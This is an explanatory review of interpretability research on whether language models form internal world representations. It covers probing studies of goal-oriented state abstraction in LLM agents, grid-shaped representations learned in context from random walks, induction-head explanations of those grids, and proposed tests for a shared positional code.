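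Li and colleagues make this precise with state abstraction, an idea from reinforcement learning. An abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s of the world to a simpler description φ(s), which several states can share. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and let π*(s) be the best action in s. Levels of abstraction differ in what two states must have in common before φ may merge them.

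| Level | What merged states have in common | What it keeps in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | everything | all details, including the containers' names |
| World-irrelevant | the reward and the next abstract state for every action | where every object is and should be, and the agent's position |
| Q*-irrelevant | Q*(s, a) for every action a | the agent's position, what it holds, what is nearby, which containers it still has to visit, and the next object |
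| π*-irrelevant | π*(s) | the next object and its direction |

The names refer to the details that φ discards. A π*-irrelevant abstraction, for example, drops whatever is irrelevant to the best action.

In an earlier study, researchers had read the board state from a network trained on the game Othello. Li and colleagues point out that the legal moves alone reveal most of the board, so the levels are nearly the same in Othello and the result cannot show which one the network learned. They designed their own task so that the levels differ.

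They trained probes, small networks with two layers, on the activity from which the model predicts its next action. For questions about a particular object, the probe also received a vector for that object. They converted each probe's score x into a recovery rate,

recovery rate = 100% × max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β)

where β is the score for guessing in proportion to how often each answer occurs. This baseline does not measure how much a probe could memorise, as control tasks do.

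### The goal or the whole scene

Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, reached the goal in 3% of problems when its prompt contained two worked examples and in 88% after fine-tuning on the task. The table shows the recovery rates for both.

| Variable | Coarsest level that keeps it | Two examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | raw | 21% | 18% |
| Current contents of the containers | world-irrelevant | 4% | 8% |
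| Agent's position | Q*-irrelevant | 17% | 98% |
| Objects the agent holds | Q*-irrelevant | 32% | 29% |
| Objects nearby | Q*-irrelevant | 44% | 91% |
| Containers still to visit | Q*-irrelevant | 0% | 59% |
| Next object | π*-irrelevant | 12% | 80% |
| Direction of the next object | π*-irrelevant | 18% | 92% |

Fine-tuning strengthened the representation of most variables that the goal requires and hardly changed the rest. Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft model that solved 19% of the problems without fine-tuning, showed the same pattern more weakly. Li and colleagues conclude that models that do the task reasonably well keep a goal-oriented abstraction.

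Part of this result was inevitable, because the next object and its direction largely determine the words the model is about to write, so a competent model must have that information. The result for the containers still to visit is more informative, because they concern later moves. What the agent holds is an exception to the pattern, because fine-tuning did not make it easier to read from the model even though it matters for planning.

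A variant of the task gives better evidence that the goal determines what the model encodes. In it, the agent could paint objects, but only in a colour they didn't already have. Li and colleagues probed whether the model encoded that a nearby object lacked a given colour. The recovery rate was 0% in a model fine-tuned on the original task, where colour is irrelevant, and 38% in one fine-tuned on the variant.

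The fine-tuned model still had information about the rest of the scene, but at other positions in the text. Probes had a 96% recovery rate for the containers' contents when they read the model's activity at the mentions of each object instead of at the point where it chooses an action. Attention could retrieve this information whenever a move required it. However, the prompt names each object close to its container, so the activity there could reflect the nearby text without any model of the world.

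These probes do not show whether the code is the same for all objects. The researchers tested the probes on new problems, but not on a separate vocabulary. They also did not intervene on the model's activity, and they acknowledge that a model may not use the information a probe can recover.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and no later work seems to have repeated the comparison on newer ones. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) studies a related question using programs outside the model. These programs convert the text of an agent's interactions into variables, such as the current location and the places already searched, and drop observations once they have extracted the relevant information. For most groups of variables, removing the group significantly reduced the agent's success rate, by up to 36.1 percentage points. This shows that an agent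 can work from a compact record, but not that a model forms one internally.

### A map from a random walk

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid that the prompt never described. A random walk moved between horizontal and vertical neighbours, and the prompt listed the words in the order of the walk. The model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. Its accuracy was the total probability it gave to valid neighbours.

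To look for the grid inside the model, the researchers averaged each word's activity over its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. They plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, called the first two principal components. As the prompt grew, the words in the later layers moved into a recognisable grid. They also calculated the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

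where hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would also be zero if all the words had the same activity, so the researchers repeated the analysis with standardised activity and found similar but noisier results.

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first reorganises its representations and that this allows it to predict valid neighbours.

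The new arrangement competes with what the words already mean. When the researchers placed words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a later one, as on the ring. When the ring held the days of the week in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, the model predicted the new neighbours well when given enough text. Behaviour can follow a structure that accounts for less of the activity than another structure does, as with the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

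### Copying words and averaging neighbours

Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler mechanism in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Two consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid. After "apple", a model can therefore copy the word that followed an earlier "apple" and always be right, without representing the grid.

Park and colleagues had considered memorisation. They calculated the chance that a word has already appeared at least once among l words drawn from n,

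p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

and showed that neither this curve nor a version requiring two appearances matched the model's accuracy. But this rules out only perfect copying after one or two appearances, and a real copying mechanism may improve more gradually.

Arditi tested copying by removing attention heads. The induction heads that do this kind of copying rely on previous-token heads, which pass information about each word to the next position. Accuracy was about 0.90 in the intact model, 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads, 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads and 0.85 without 32 random heads. The grid remained when the induction heads were removed but disappeared when the previous-token heads were removed.

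A small example shows why previous-token heads could produce a grid. Put the words a and b in the top row of a 2 × 2 grid, with d below a and c below b. Give the four words vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so that the squared distance between any two is 2. Then add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

a′ = a + ½(b + d)

b′ = b + ½(a + c)

c′ = c + ½(b + d)

d′ = d + ½(a + c)

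The squared distance between neighbours falls to 1, while the squared distance across each diagonal stays at 2, so the four points now form a square. Arditi did this with 16 random vectors and got a clear 4 × 4 grid.

On this account, the activity at any one occurrence of a word mainly contains that word and the one before it, and the grid appears when a researcher averages over many occurrences. The model's activity fits this account. For example, when "math" followed "plane", the activity at "math" tended to lie between the averages for the two words. Arditi acknowledges that the account has difficulty explaining why the grid emerges late in the prompt, since previous-token heads work from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a fuller theory, in which representations converge both over the length of the prompt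 and from layer to layer.

The grid may still matter for the model's predictions. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the three directions that best captured the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no such effect. The drop added to the drop from removing the two strongest copying heads, so the heads and the grid directions contribute in at least partly different ways. However, if the grid directions contain information about neighbouring words, removing them could harm copying even in a model that never uses the grid as a map.

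Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and both shapes appeared in the network's activity, in directions at right angles to each other. They reason that copying alone would have produced a single blend. But principal components are always at right angles, and averaging over both sets of neighbours could also produce both shapes.

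Their patching experiment is open to a similar objection. Patching activity from a walk on one graph into a prompt about the other raised the scores of words that were neighbours on the first graph, including pairs that the second prompt had never shown together. But the first prompt had almost certainly shown those pairs, so the patch could have carried an answer that the model had already copied.

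### From a map to a new task

A map would allow a model to do more than predict neighbours. In the 2 × 2 example, the step from left to right is the same in both rows:

b′ − a′ = c′ − d′ = ½(b + c − a − d)

A model could use such steps to find a word two places away, but it could not do so by copying one neighbour. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. After the walk, they gave the model pairs of words that demonstrated a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to another word.

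The four open models that Lepori and colleagues tested did poorly, although the grid was present in the models' activity. The models' best results, about 40%, were on the 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The grid was also weaker in the activity for the same words when they appeared in the example pairs. The researchers call the representations largely "inert".

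They also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models from 2025, which write out their reasoning. Some had moderate success when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models performed almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* similarly reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 80–86% of the time on small mazes when the prompt listed their connections. These models reasoned much better about a grid described in the text than about one they had to infer from a walk.

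In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that nine models from seven families improved when up to 32 complete demonstrations came before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and answer, and used the same grid with the fruit names in different places.

A linear probe could decode which fruits were neighbours equally well with and without demonstrations in the prompt, but it needed different directions in the model's activity. A probe trained on activity with demonstrations failed on activity without them. When the prompt contained demonstrations, erasing the probe's directions hurt performance more than erasing random ones, which suggests that the model had begun to use the information.

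Reliance on the map explains only part of the improvement, since demonstrations on a grid of a different shape also helped. The researchers note that models may learn shortcuts, such as eliminating candidates.

### The same grid with different words

Most of this evidence comes from examining one set of words in one arrangement at a time. A grid-shaped plot then shows that the model's activity reflects which words are neighbours, but not that the model has a code for grid positions that stays the same when other words occupy them.

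In the 2 × 2 example, two sets of words can each form a perfect square without sharing a left-to-right direction. The step from left to right, ½(b + c − a − d), is a combination of only the vectors for those four words. If four new words replace them, with vectors at right angles to the old ones, the new step is at right angles to the old step. The parallelism score between the sets is then 0, and a decoder trained to tell left from right on one set performs at chance on the other.

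Ransome's measurements suggest that the real model is closer to this case than to a shared code. The two main directions of the map were very similar across walks with the same words in the same places. They were nearly unrelated when both words and places changed, and barely aligned even when the same words moved to new places. The comparison covered only these two directions, so a shared code could still exist in others.

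Matsutani and colleagues' probe may seem to show such a code, because it worked on prompts outside its training set, which seem to have had the fruits in new places. But it judged whether two fruits were neighbours from the distance between their projected activities:

P(neighbours) = σ(β − ‖Wᵀhᵤ − Wᵀhᵥ‖²)

Here hᵤ and hᵥ are the average activities for the two fruits, W projects them onto a few directions, β is a fitted constant and σ converts the result into a probability. Averaging over neighbours brings adjacent words closer together in any arrangement, so this probe could score above chance even without a common code for places. The researchers' baseline of random activity does not include that averaging.

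Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, come closer to separating places from words. They assigned four words to each place on a hidden grid and left some pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt. Gemma 2 27B still favoured the missing pairs. But the four words for each place were similar in meaning (all animals, for example), so the model could have treated them alike because it already knew they were similar. Using unrelated words for each place would remove that explanation.

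A direct test would train a decoder on prompts that use one set of words and test it on prompts that use another. Left and right are poor labels because the same sequence of words fits both a grid and its mirror image. Mirroring does not change a word's number of neighbours, so the decoder could learn to tell corner words, which have two, from middle words, which have four. The experimenter would have to show all words equally often, since a long random walk visits a middle word about twice as often as a corner word.
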